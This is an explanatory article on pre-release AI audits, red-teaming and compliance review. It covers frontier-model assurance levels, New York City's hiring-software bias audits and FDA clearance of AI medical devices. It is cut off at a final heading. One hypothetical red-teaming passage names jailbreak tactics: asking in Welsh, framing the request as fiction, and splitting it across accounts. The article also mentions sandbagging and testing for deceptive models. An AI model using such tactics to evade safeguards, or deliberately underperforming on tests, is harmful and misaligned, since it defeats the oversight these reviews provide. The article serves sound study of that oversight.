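# Independent audits, red-teaming and compliance review before AI systems are released to the public

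## What audits, red-teaming and compliance reviews are

In an independent review before release, someone other than the developer examines an AI system, or the company behind it, before the public can use it. The reviewer may be a government agency, a consultancy, a non-profit laboratory or a specialist on a short contract. The system may be a program that ranks job applicants or a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The work takes three main forms. An audit examines a system or company against stated claims or rules and reports a conclusion. In red-teaming, testers try to make a system behave harmfully or to defeat its safeguards, the measures that limit harmful use, so that the developer can fix the weaknesses. A compliance review checks whether the system and its documentation meet the laws and standards that apply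 to it.

Some older industries came under such review only after people had died. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of medicines, for which approval before sale became mandatory only after a sulfanilamide product killed more than 100 people in 1937. In aviation, by contrast, industry leaders themselves pushed for the American Air Commerce Act of 1926 because they believed aeroplanes would never reach their commercial potential without federal safety standards. According to the paper, review of frontier AI was mostly voluntary at the end of 2025. A few developers took part, and most outside evaluators had no more access to a model than an ordinary user did.

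### An invented release

Suppose a company is about to release a chatbot named Wren. Its system card, the document in which a developer reports the tests and risk judgements behind a release, states that Wren refused 98 of 100 requests for help with malware. It also states that the company tested the version it will sell.

The auditor checks whether those statements are true. She asks for the test logs, reruns a sample of the hundred requests, and compares the tested model's identifier with that of the model on the company's servers. She also talks to the engineer who signed the release checklist. Suppose she finds that the test ran on an earlier checkpoint, a version of the model saved before the last round of training. Her report describes what she examined, what she could not examine, and her conclusion that the statement about the version is false.

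The red-teamer cares little about the statement and tries to get the model to write the malware. He asks for it in Welsh, then asks for a novel whose hero writes a virus, then splits the job into a dozen innocent-looking requests and spreads them over several accounts. If one of these works, he has found a jailbreak, a way of getting the model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. He gives the company a list of successful attacks, with transcripts and an assessment of how serious each one is and how much skill it took.

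The compliance reviewer starts by identifying the countries where Wren will be sold and the legal duties that follow. She then checks whether the file contains the documents each regulator expects and whether the screen tells users that they are talking to a machine. She delivers a list of duties met and unmet, and under some regimes a certificate or filing also goes to the authorities.

Wren could pass any one of these reviews and fail the others. The figure of 98 refusals may be accurate even if the Welsh trick works every time, and a complete file can contain a false number. A clean result from the red-teamer is the hardest to interpret because it depends heavily on his skill. Brundage and colleagues point out that the worst behaviour an evaluation finds is only a lower bound on the worst the system can do.

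In practice, these activities overlap. Brundage and his co-authors divide audits into verification, which checks whether a specific claim is true, and evaluation, which covers any measurement of a system or the organisation that runs it. Under this definition, red-teaming is one of an auditor's methods, and the law is one of the standards she may audit against. The distinction still matters when a company announces that outsiders have "tested" its model, because the word could refer to any of these activities.

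### Who reviews, and what they can see

In a first-party review, the developer checks its own system. Some companies have internal audit departments that are partly independent of the product teams, but Brundage and colleagues consider these too close to the company to give credible assurance alone. They cite the Boeing 737 MAX crashes as a warning about self-certification under commercial pressure. In quality management, a second party is a customer who checks a supplier, as when a bank tests Wren before buying it. Writers on AI also use the term for an outsider whom the developer hires and directs. Strictly, a third party has no stake in the product or the sale, but in AI the term usually covers any person or body outside the developer, whether or not the developer pays them.

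An evaluator whose fee does not depend on the result may still want next year's contract or continued access to next year's models. Enron, the American energy company that collapsed after an accounting scandal, paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. Readers who see "third-party" on a system card therefore cannot tell from that term who chose the evaluator or who paid.

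Access matters at least as much as independence. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three depths of access to a model. With black-box access, the evaluator sends requests and reads the outputs, as a customer or a criminal would. This is enough to find many jailbreaks and dangerous capabilities. If the developer also supplies a "helpful-only" version, which does not refuse, and switches off the classifiers (separate models that label requests or outputs and often block harmful ones), the evaluator can estimate what Wren could do if every safeguard failed. Some developers also show the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before its answer, which helps evaluators tell a model that cannot do a task from one that declines to. Even so, sampling alone rarely supports high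 confidence, because a better prompt might succeed where a thousand attempts have failed.

Grey-box access gives an evaluator a limited view of a model's internals. This may include log-probabilities, which record how likely the model was to produce each possible next piece of text. Instead of asking the same question a thousand times to see whether the model ever complies, the evaluator can read off the probability of the opening words of a compliant answer, which is a less noisy measurement. Charnock and colleagues note that outsiders can also use log-probabilities to work out a model's size and architecture, which is a risk for the developer.

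An evaluator with white-box access can see everything inside the model, including its activations (the numbers it computes while it produces an answer), and can fine-tune it (train it a little further). She can then look for capabilities that prompting never brings out. A few hours of fine-tuning might remove Wren's refusals, and questioning alone would not have shown how easy they were to remove. Access to internals may also help with sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms on a test.

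None of this would necessarily reveal that the company tested the wrong checkpoint, that a manager overruled the safety team, or that a second, unannounced model exists. To find such problems, a reviewer needs training logs, incident reports, minutes, records of release decisions, and interviews. Brundage and colleagues call much of this "outside-the-box" access. But company documents can't alert a reviewer to a jailbreak that nobody at the company has found.

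Terms for evaluators' levels of access are not yet standardized. Charnock et al. allow black-box access to include chain of thought and treat fine-tuning as white-box, whereas Brundage et al. classify chain of thought as grey-box and fine-tuning as outside-the-box. A list of what an evaluator received is therefore more informative than the label "grey-box access" alone.

Time belongs on that list too. Charnock and colleagues found that evaluators' access before release ranged from none to more than 20 business days. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. A longer window lets evaluators debug their tests and design new ones, which reduces both missed dangers and false alarms. The paper sorts model access and information into three levels, AL1 to AL3, intended to make concrete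 the "appropriate" access called for in an EU code of practice. The levels grade what an evaluator gets, not how far a reader can rely on her conclusion.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

For that purpose, Brundage and colleagues propose AI Assurance Levels (AALs), a four-step scale of how much confidence an audit of a frontier developer can justify. An auditor could conclude with very high assurance that a company's safeguards are poor, so a high level does not mean that the company is safe. The costs below are the group's loose estimates. The dates are its forecasts from January 2026, and those for the upper levels assumed that large investments would begin soon.

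| Level | Duration | Typical access | Estimated cost | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several model versions, chain of thought, selected documents | $300,000–$600,000 | Now |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access, internal safety documents, interviews across departments | About $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models, any relevant record or employee | Several million dollars a year | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
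| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident logs and short-notice inspections | Several million dollars a year | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

At AAL-1, auditors run their own tests for dangerous capabilities, do some red-teaming, read what the company gives them and interview a few key people. They can catch capabilities that standard methods reveal, and glaring gaps between policy and documentation. They largely take the company's statements at face value. If Wren's makers say they tested the final version, an AAL-1 auditor will probably repeat the claim. According to the proposal, some professions would not call this an audit, and one of the first examples is METR's review of Anthropic's own report on the risk of sabotage by its models. METR is a non-profit that evaluates frontier models.

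AAL-2 rests mainly on evidence that the auditors gather themselves. They reproduce a sample of the company's evaluations, check that the models they examined match the ones in use, and compare release checklists and escalation logs with what staff say happened. These checks should reveal cherry-picked results or an evaluation run on the wrong checkpoint. AAL-2 still assumes that the sampled areas are representative and that nobody is actively deceiving the auditors. The auditors would also miss a "shadow" system that the company never mentioned. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

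At AAL-3, everything the company does is in scope unless someone agrees otherwise. Auditors follow training runs, releases and exceptions to safety rules as they happen, and someone other than the company pays them. They should detect most concealment, but this depends on the monitoring equipment working and on at least one auditor being honest and competent. A very sceptical outsider would not rely on such an audit when the stakes were extreme.

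AAL-4 removes most of the remaining need for trust. It borrows from arms control, where inspectors assume that the other side will cheat if it can. Separate teams inspect sites at short notice, chips produce signed records of what they are running, technicians take apart samples of hardware to look for tampering, and employees can earn bounties for reporting unaccounted-for computing. The remaining risks are an evasion technique that nobody has thought of and an unknown flaw in well-studied cryptography. AAL-4 is intended for uses such as checking an agreement between the United States and China.

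The top two levels are out of reach mainly because an auditor must know that the company has left out nothing important, which is much harder to prove than a specific claim is to check. For example, someone can carry a model out of a data centre on a USB stick, or switch off a safety feature with a small edit. Compute accounting is a partial solution. Auditors compare the work a company's chips could have done with the work the company declares, and look for a gap large enough to hide a training run. Doing this reliably is still a research problem.

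Secrecy is another obstacle, because the information that would convince a sceptic is often what a thief or competitor most wants. Zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method, let a company prove a statement about its model without revealing the model, but they currently need too much computation for practical use at this scale. Anthropic and the UK institute have tried an evaluation inside protected hardware that kept each side's secrets from the other, though only with small models not in commercial use. The last difficulty is maintaining oversight after the first inspection. One low-tech option is an embedded evaluator, who works inside the developer with continuing access to its systems and staff, as supervisors already do at large banks and nuclear plants.

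The scale deserves some caution because its more than forty authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, organisations that could expect work from an auditing regime. Brundage, in *The Launch of AVERI*, describes his institute as "not trying to be the auditors exactly", although it plans pilot audits. These interests do not make the levels wrong. The most useful part of the levels is the list of what each kind of audit cannot detect, which a seller of audits has little reason to exaggerate.

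### What the industry body asks of outsiders

*Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include frontier developers, describes three functions for outside reviewers. The closest to an audit is confirmation, in which the assessor may rerun the developer's tests, check whether they measure the right thing, or examine the reasoning that connects the results to the decision to release. A typical question is whether a hacking competition measures real offensive skill or a talent for puzzles.

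Robustness assessment uses methods that the developer did not use. It includes adversarial testing, or red-teaming, which consists of structured attempts to get around safeguards with techniques a malicious actor might use. In supplementation, outsiders provide the developer with expertise or extra staff. For instance, a biologist might design a test that nobody on the staff could write. This may greatly improve the safety work, but unlike robustness assessment, it does not check the developer's claims.

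The Frontier Model Forum's approach to outside assessment excludes broader auditing and regulatory compliance. Developers engage assessors at the times and depths they expect to be most informative, and outside work complements internal processes without replacing them. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company and to change the scope when they find something troubling, because a correct finding about one product can mislead. For example, Wren may be well guarded while a corporate client uses a version with fewer filters, and the stored model may be easy to steal.

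The Forum has a fair case. Developers know where their models are close to dangerous, and qualified assessors are scarce, so assessors may find more problems per week of work if the developer directs them. But a reader who doubts the developer's judgement gains little from an assessment whose scope the developer chose.

### What makes a review a precondition

A precondition is a step that must be completed before release. The requirement can come from different sources, including the law. For example, a manufacturer cannot lawfully market a new medicine until a regulator approves it, and the European Union requires a conformity assessment for some AI products to show that they meet legal requirements before sale.

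A developer may instead promise in its own policy that outsiders will test each major model before launch. This promise has some force because staff, customers and journalists can hold the company to it. But the company can usually rewrite the policy, and evaluators who depend on its goodwill for access are poorly placed to insist on testing.

A review may also be a condition of something the developer wants. Wren could go on sale without an audit, but an insurer might refuse to cover it, a health ministry might refuse to buy it, or a statute might limit the company's liability only if the company is audited. Brundage and colleagues favour audit requirements in public procurement but are wary of liability shields. They think a broad shield in return for a shallow audit by unqualified people would leave almost everyone worse off. Incentives also don't work on a developer that does not want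 the reward. Brundage and colleagues mention Safe Superintelligence Inc., which does not prioritise selling to business customers or even releasing products.

Whether or not a review is required, the consequences of a bad result depend on the reviewer's powers. If the Welsh jailbreak turns up five days before Wren's launch, a regulator that can withhold approval can make the company wait. An adviser can only write a memo, which the company weighs against the launch date. An evaluator with the right to publish cannot delay the launch either, but the company knows that its customers will read the findings. Many evaluators of frontier models have had less power than that, because they work under confidential contracts and developers can influence the timing, scope and publication of the results.

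It is easy to confuse whether an audit is required with whether the auditor can block a release. A law can require an audit but give the auditor no veto, so a company may still release its product after a damning report. A voluntary agreement could in principle let an outsider stop a launch.

### How a conclusion expires

A month after release, Wren's makers let it browse the web, loosen a filter that had annoyed paying customers and replace one classifier with a cheaper one. The name and underlying checkpoint are the same, but the red-teamer tested a version of the product that no longer exists.

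Brundage and colleagues call this configuration drift and warn that it can make an audit's conclusion misleading within days or weeks. Drift can also happen during the review. Evaluators have seen developers update a model halfway through an evaluation, which invalidated the earlier results, and switch to a weaker or compressed version without notice when their servers were overloaded.

The proposed remedy is to limit each conclusion to a specific model version, set of safeguards and route to the user. If any of these changes materially, the conclusion is no longer treated as valid until someone reviews it again. Governance and safety culture change slowly enough for a deep review once or twice a year. A new release or a serious incident should trigger its own review, and day-to-day behaviour needs automatic monitoring.

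The word "materially" is hard to apply. Financial auditors have thresholds for material misstatements, but AI auditors have no agreed figure for how large a change in capability should reopen a case. They also cannot always tell that something has changed. Tools such as stampr-AI check a model's outputs for a "fingerprint" and may reveal that a company has swapped one model for another. There has been little research on whether such tools would detect a new classifier or a rewritten system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's first message), and a company can change either in an afternoon.

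## New York City's bias audits of hiring software

An employer in New York City may not use certain kinds of hiring software unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. This is the main provision of Local Law 144, which the city enacted in 2021 and brought into effect in July 2023. According to *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), no other jurisdiction had yet required bias audits of commercial algorithms. The duty falls on the employer, although most employers lease their tools from a vendor. A vendor may therefore sell software that nobody has audited.

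### Which tools the law covers

The law applies to software that uses machine learning, statistics or AI to produce a score, ranking, classification or recommendation, and that "substantially" assists or replaces human discretion in hiring or promotion. The law's reach depends largely on the meaning of "substantially". The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, defined it in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). A tool meets the definition if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way, such as a manager's judgement.

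The law can cover a program that screens CVs and picks people for interview, even if a manager makes the final choice. It does not cover a program that only transcribes video interviews.

### What the auditor calculates

An auditor is not independent if she has ever helped to use, develop or distribute the tool. She is also not independent if, during the audit, she works for the vendor or for an employer that wants to use the tool, or has a financial interest in either. The definition requires no licence or qualification. The audit fee evidently does not disqualify her, since employers have to hire someone to do the audit.

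Her main job is arithmetic. The selection rate is the share of a group's applicants whom the tool moves forward. The impact ratio is that rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. Suppose that 500 men and 300 women apply for a job, and the software selects 200 of the men and 90 of the women:

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 500 | 200 | 40% | 1.00 |
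| Women | 300 | 90 | 30% | 0.75 |

The women's ratio is 0.30 divided by 0.40, or 0.75. The auditor repeats the calculation for racial and ethnic groups and for combinations such as Hispanic women.

Under the four-fifths rule, US federal agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate. The women in the example fall below this threshold, though six more selections would have brought their ratio to exactly 0.80. The rule is a guideline, and a ratio on either side of the threshold does not settle whether an employer has discriminated.

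Local Law 144 requires the employer to publish the impact ratio of 0.75 but sets no minimum. National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* reports that DCWP's guidance does not require employers to act on the result. In one of DCWP's examples, a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit" has an impact ratio of 0.33 for Asian women. An employer could publish that figure and keep using the tool without violating Local Law 144, although other discrimination laws would still apply.

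For tools that score applicants, the auditor calculates a scoring rate, the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. This rate can be a poor guide to how each group fares in hiring. If 500 men and 500 women apply and exactly half of each group scores above the median, the impact ratio is 1.00. The employer might then interview only the top 50 scorers, 45 of them men, and the audit would not show that disparity.

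The data should come from real use of the tool, by one employer or by several whose records the auditor pools. An employer that has never used the tool may rely on other companies' records or on test data, which can be artificial. So an audit before first use has no evidence of how the tool works with that employer's applicants. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the rules largely let the auditor decide how to access the algorithm and what evidence to collect. An auditor can do the required calculations from a table of past applicants without querying the software, and so needs less access than the black-box access that evaluators of frontier models usually get.

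The employer must then post a summary on the employment section of its website. The summary includes the date of the audit, the source of the data, the rates and ratios, the number of people whose sex or race was unknown, and the date the employer first used the tool. The employer must also notify candidates at least ten business days before using the tool on them. The notice explains how to ask for another selection process if the employer offers one, which it need not do. Penalties run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

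### What searches for the audits found

Publishing the audits was meant to help applicants avoid biased employers and lead employers to choose fairer tools. Wright and colleagues tested whether an applicant could find the audits. They started with employers that had recently hired Cornell graduates, then added the country's top 100 internship providers, as well as employers whose audits they had already found. They removed firms far from New York and randomly sampled 391 employers from the rest.

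In October and November 2023, 155 students searched the employers' websites and job listings as a job seeker might, for up to 30 minutes per employer. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in the city, 14 (about 5%) had posted an audit and 12 (about 4%) had posted a notice. These rates are not estimates for New York as a whole, since Cornell graduates mostly take professional jobs. Adding employers already known to have audits probably raised the count.

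A missing audit does not prove a violation. The employer may not use such a tool, may have decided that its tool falls outside the law, may still be looking for an auditor, or may have posted the report somewhere hard to find. The students did not apply for jobs, so they could not have seen a notice emailed to applicants afterwards. Less innocently, some employers may not know about the law, and some may have paid for an audit and hidden it. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because an outsider can count the employers that comply but cannot tell which of the others are breaking the law.

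Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8. Yet auditors told the same research group in interviews that many, if not most, tools on the market have ratios below 0.8, and that some clients had paid for audits and declined to post them. One employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 for two groups, and the researchers could not establish why. A lawyer might well advise against publishing, because a single continuing violation of Local Law 144 could cost at most $547,500 a year, while a discrimination suit that used the published figures could cost far more.

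Results were less favorable in a larger collection of audits. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) gathered all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024, and 53% had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. The findings conflict less than they seem to, because an audit may contain dozens of ratios and one below 0.8 is enough to put it among the 53%.

The bigger problem in their collection is missing data. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had not given their race or sex, and in several these applicants outnumbered the rest. Suppose 200 more people in the earlier example had not given their sex. If all 200 were women whom the software rejected, the women's selection rate would be 90 out of 500, or 18%, and their impact ratio would fall to 0.45. If all 200 were women whom it selected, the ratio would be 1.45. Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation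 for the published audits with enough information and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They concede that the applicants with missing data are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed that these applicants resembled the others, the share fell to 28%.

Some audits had simpler flaws. One used a random-number function to make up applicants' scores, so its results had nothing to do with the tool. For 86% of the audits, the researchers could not find the date the employer first used the tool, which the law requires employers to publish. Many audits also lacked a version number, so a reader could not tell whether the vendor had changed the software since the audit.

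### The Comptroller's audit of the enforcer

The New York State Comptroller, who audits government agencies, examined DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results in December 2025. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, is the most detailed summary. It appeared on the blog of DCI Consulting, a firm that sells these bias audits.

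DCWP reviewed 32 companies and identified one instance of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving audit quality, auditor independence, data and public posting. One company could have several potential violations, so the count does not show that 17 of the 32 companies broke the law. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), DCWP had neither followed its own enforcement workbook nor consulted the city's technology office.

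All 32 companies came from lists of employers that had published audits, so the comparison measures how well DCWP read those audits. It doesn't cover employers that posted nothing, which are the harder problem.

DCWP relied on complaints for those. When the Comptroller's staff called 311, the city's helpline, to complain about hiring software, 75% of the calls never reached DCWP, and an operator told one caller to take the complaint to the employer. In testimony on a City Council bill, DCWP had cited the small number of complaints and described its approach as "education-first". But a rejected applicant rarely knows whether software ranked her, and even if she guessed right, her complaint would probably not have reached DCWP.

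DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that, with limited resources, it relied mainly on complaints. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's thirteen recommendations and part of another. It promised better handling of complaints, technical help with reviewing audits, and checks on whether employers renew their audits each year. It declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had identified. Wright and colleagues had understood the law to give DCWP no power to investigate on its own initiative. The Comptroller concluded that DCWP did have that power but rarely used it, so its refusal to look for violations without complaints seems more like a choice than a legal constraint.

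DCWP's capacity grew in 2026 under a new commissioner, Sam Levine. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026) describes a new division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists who will help the agency build cases. On 1 October, DCWP and two other city agencies declared that companies remain responsible for breaking the law when they rely on an algorithm (Legal 500, *New York City Broadens Its Consumer Protection And Antitrust Enforcement Agenda*, 2026). A bill from May would add an office within DCWP to handle complaints about AI (Hoodline, 2026). None of this sets a pass mark or widens the definition of a covered tool. It is also unclear how much of the new capacity will go to hiring software. DCWP's largest settlement that autumn, $131.5 million from the delivery company DoorDash, concerned workers' pay.

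A December 2025 change to New York State's Human Rights Law may matter more. The law now says that a practice can be discriminatory because of its effects, even if nobody intended them. Federal agencies had meanwhile begun to step back from such cases on President Trump's orders. A published ratio of 0.75 could now help a rejected applicant bring a claim under state law, which gives employers a reason to fix their tools but also another reason not to publish their ratios.

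### Deciding that the law does not apply

Critics of Local Law 144 argue that employers can avoid it by deciding that their tool falls outside it, which is easy on paper. If an employer gives the software's score 30% of the weight in its decisions, and the interview and references 35% each, no audit is necessary because the score does not outweigh every other criterion. If the score's weight rises to 40% and the others fall to 30% each, the law applies, even though the software and the applicants are the same and only the employer's account of its own procedure has changed.

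Some evidence suggests that employers use this freedom. Consumer Reports wrote to the companies in the Cornell sample, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply. Another employer in the sample posted an audit under a long disclaimer saying that the law did not cover its tool. Others told applicants that they did not rely "solely" on software, which is not enough to put a tool outside the law.

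The 23 replies are weak evidence of evasion, though. Some of those companies may use no such software, and one respondent said it used these tools elsewhere but not for New York jobs. An employer that actually gives a score little weight also reduces the harm a biased score can do. But a score may matter more in practice than the written policy says, for example if a recruiter with 2,000 applications reads only the first 50 on the software's list.

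Nobody knows how many employers use this loophole. Employers do not have to record or file their reasons for deciding that they are exempt, and applicants have no formal way to challenge the decision. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a central public register of audits, which would save researchers hundreds of hours of searching but would list only the employers that had decided the law applied to them. Requiring every employer that uses hiring software to submit a short filing, with its reasons for claiming any exemption, would do more to close the gap.

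### What the ratios leave out

An impact ratio does not measure how well the software picks workers. A program that ignored the CVs and drew names at random would score close to 1.00 for every large group. A tool with a ratio of 0.75 might be testing a skill that the job requires, which is a possible defence under federal discrimination law. The required audit does not show whether a tool is doing either of these things.

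Totals can also hide differences between jobs. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), a study of Barcelona's public employment agency, found that women made up similar shares of the people registered (51.5%) and those hired (49.8%), but that the impact ratio was 0.786 in shortlisting for mid-salary jobs and 0.758 for full-time jobs. A New York auditor could catch such a gap by examining those shortlists separately, but could easily miss it by pooling records from several employers and many kinds of work.

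An auditor may also leave out the impact ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, because a few people can change the ratio a lot. Wright and colleagues found that employers had omitted 20% of the ratios for this reason, mostly those for Indigenous groups.

Local Law 144 does not require figures for age or disability, so an employer could comply without anyone checking how its software treats applicants who are over 40 or have a disability. Software built around a timed puzzle could reject nearly every applicant with a particular disability while the published ratios for sex and race stayed close to 1.00. Federal law protects these applicants, but they have to find the evidence themselves. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a man who says he made more than 150 applications through Workday's hiring platform alleges that its AI discriminated against older people. National Law Review's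 *AI Employment Law* reports that in May 2025 a federal court conditionally allowed the age claims to proceed as a collective action.

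## United States review of medical AI devices before sale

In the United States, a company that makes an AI program to read X-rays usually cannot sell the program until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal agency that regulates medicines and medical devices, has authorised it. By contrast, a New York employer can publish a poor audit of its hiring software and keep using the software.

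FDA's list of AI-enabled devices had 1,614 entries as of its 4 September 2026 update, according to *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026), a guide from IntuitionLabs, a consultancy for drug and device companies. About three-quarters of the devices are for radiology. FDA compiles the list by searching public documents for AI-related terms, so the true number is probably higher.

### The three routes to market

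The FDA sorts medical devices into Class I (low risk), Class II (moderate risk) and Class III (high risk). The class largely determines what a company must prove before sale. Most AI devices so far have fallen into Class II, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026).

Class II devices generally need 510(k) clearance. The company must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already legally on sale. Both must have the same intended use. If their technological characteristics differ, the company must also show that the differences raise no different questions of safety and effectiveness, and that its device is at least as safe and effective as the predicate.

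If the predicate finds fractures with hand-written rules and the new device uses a neural network, FDA could still accept the comparison because the same questions apply to both: how many fractures does the software miss, and how many does it report that aren't there? The comparison would fail if the new device sent patients home before a doctor had seen the X-ray, because its intended use would be different.

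FDA can clear a medical AI device on fairly light evidence. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) points out that 510(k) clearance does not require prospective human testing, in which researchers try a device on new patients and record the results. A company may be able to rely on stored images instead. FDA bases its decision on the information the company submits and does not inspect its premises first. The process is therefore closer to a compliance review than to red-teaming, although FDA can refuse clearance.

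A new kind of device with no predicate goes into Class III by default, even if its risk is modest. De Novo classification can move such a device out of Class III if its risk is low or moderate. The company must show that the general rules for all devices, such as the duty to report injuries, give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness, either alone or with special controls for that type of device. If FDA agrees, the device can serve as a predicate for later ones. PolicyRisk's *FDA Gives Radiology Detection Software a Regulatory Middle Ground* describes how this process opened the 510(k) route to software that detects and helps diagnose disease on scans.

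Premarket approval is for Class III devices. The company has to develop clinical evidence for its own device and cannot rely on a comparison to an existing device. PAPNET, a system that rechecked cervical smears, took this route in 1995. IntuitionLabs describes it as the first AI device that FDA authorised.

Of the 1,430 AI devices that FDA had authorised by the end of 2025, 1,376 (96%) went through 510(k), according to AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*. The other 54 went through De Novo or premarket approval. IntuitionLabs gives a full split only for devices up to 2023: 96.7% by 510(k), 2.9% by De Novo and 0.4% by premarket approval.

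### One tool from clearance to update

A hypothetical program called Plover marks likely fractures on X-rays of adult wrists for a doctor to check. Its maker chooses as its predicate a fracture program that the FDA cleared three years earlier. The maker runs Plover on 1,000 X-rays that it did not use in training and compares the output with the answers of a panel of radiologists. Plover finds 93% of the fractures. The maker also asks 20 doctors to read the X-rays with and without Plover, and they miss fewer fractures with it.

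FDA puts the submission on hold because nearly all the images came from one brand of X-ray machine. Plover's maker collects images from two more brands and repeats the test. FDA then clears the device, and the maker can start selling it that day. For AI devices that FDA cleared in 2025, the median time from submission to clearance was 142 days.

A year later, the maker wants to retrain Plover for a new portable X-ray machine. FDA reviews a device on the assumption that it will stay largely the same, and a change generally requires another submission. The maker avoided this by including a predetermined change control plan in its original submission, an option Congress wrote into law in 2022. Such a plan describes the changes the company intends to make and how it will develop them, test them and assess their effects. If FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without a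 new submission.

Plover's plan lets the maker release a version retrained for new machines if it finds at least 93% of the fractures in a fixed set of X-rays and raises no more false alarms than the old version. The retrained version finds 94% and meets the false alarm limit, so the maker releases it. The maker then decides to sell Plover for use on children, whose bones are still growing. The plan does not cover children, so the maker needs a new 510(k).

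Change control plans partly address the problem that an audit's conclusion expires when the system changes. The FDA agrees to the pass mark in advance, but the company tests the new version and decides whether it passed. The plan covers only changes the company foresaw. IntuitionLabs reports that 30 of the 295 AI devices in one count of 2025 clearances had such a plan.

A device can also perform worse without any update, for example if a hospital starts using Plover on much older patients. In September 2025, FDA asked for public comment on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use. Congress has since told FDA to report on whether it needs new legal powers to monitor these devices.

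### Software that FDA does not review

The FDA has authority only over software that meets the legal definition of a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed several kinds of software from that definition, including programs that support hospital administration, keep patient records, store or display certain data, or encourage healthy living and are unrelated to disease.

The same law excluded some software that helps health professionals make decisions. One condition is that the professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation. A program that suggests an antibiotic and lists its reasons might qualify. The exemption relies on the doctor to catch mistakes, but a doctor with ten minutes per patient may accept the suggestion without reading the reasons.

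The FDA recently updated its guidance on decision support and wellness products, and the Congressional Research Service describes the approach as "somewhat deregulatory". Whether software counts as a medical device depends partly on its intended use, so a general chatbot that its developer does not offer for medical purposes may fall outside the FDA's authority, even if many people ask it about symptoms such as chest pain.

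### Recalls after clearance

Lee and colleagues tested whether AI devices with weak evidence were more likely to be recalled. In November 2024, they matched the 950 AI devices then on FDA's list to its recall database. For each device, they checked FDA's public summary for a clinical validation study, either on existing data or in a prospective trial.

Sixty devices (6.3%) were linked to 182 recalls. Errors in diagnosis or measurement accounted for 109 of the recalls. Companies began 79 of the 182 recalls (43%) within a year of clearance, about double the rate earlier research found for 510(k) devices in general. The study's timing could explain part of this high share, because devices the FDA cleared in 2023 had not yet had time for a late recall.

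Among the recalled devices, those with no reported validation averaged 3.4 recalls, compared with 1.9 for devices validated on existing data and 2.0 for those with a prospective trial. After adjusting for the type of company, the period of clearance and the medical specialty, Lee and colleagues estimated that the odds of any recall were 2.8 times as high without reported validation (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7).

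This does not show that missing validation caused the recalls, because companies chose which devices to validate, and those devices may have differed in other ways. The study did not adjust for a device's complexity or the number of units in use, and a complicated scanner used in 2,000 hospitals gives people more chances to find a fault than a small program used in ten. The same problem affects the study's finding that the odds of a recall were 5.9 times as high for publicly traded companies. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too early, but the companies' products may simply be in wider use.

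The measure of validation is also imperfect. FDA's public summaries omit most of what companies submit, so a device without reported validation may still have had a validation study. 27 of the recalls involved physical or biochemical hazards, which a study of diagnostic accuracy would probably not have revealed. The US health department was "not able to confirm" the study's numbers, a spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2025), but that doesn't mean they are wrong.

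A newer study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Fraser and Caiani, 2026), found a weaker link. It followed 903 devices up to August 2024, of which 43 were recalled, after a median of 458 days. The estimated recall rate was 1.39 times as high for devices with missing information on clinical studies. The 95% interval runs from 0.84 to 3.52, so the data are compatible with no link, although the paper's conclusion reports an association.

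Neither study measures whether patients benefit. IntuitionLabs cites a review of 691 AI devices that found randomised trial data reported for only 1.6% and patient outcomes for fewer than 1%. A hospital that buys a cleared device knows that the FDA accepted the company's case, but it may have little evidence that the device will help its patients.

### The petition to exempt radiology software

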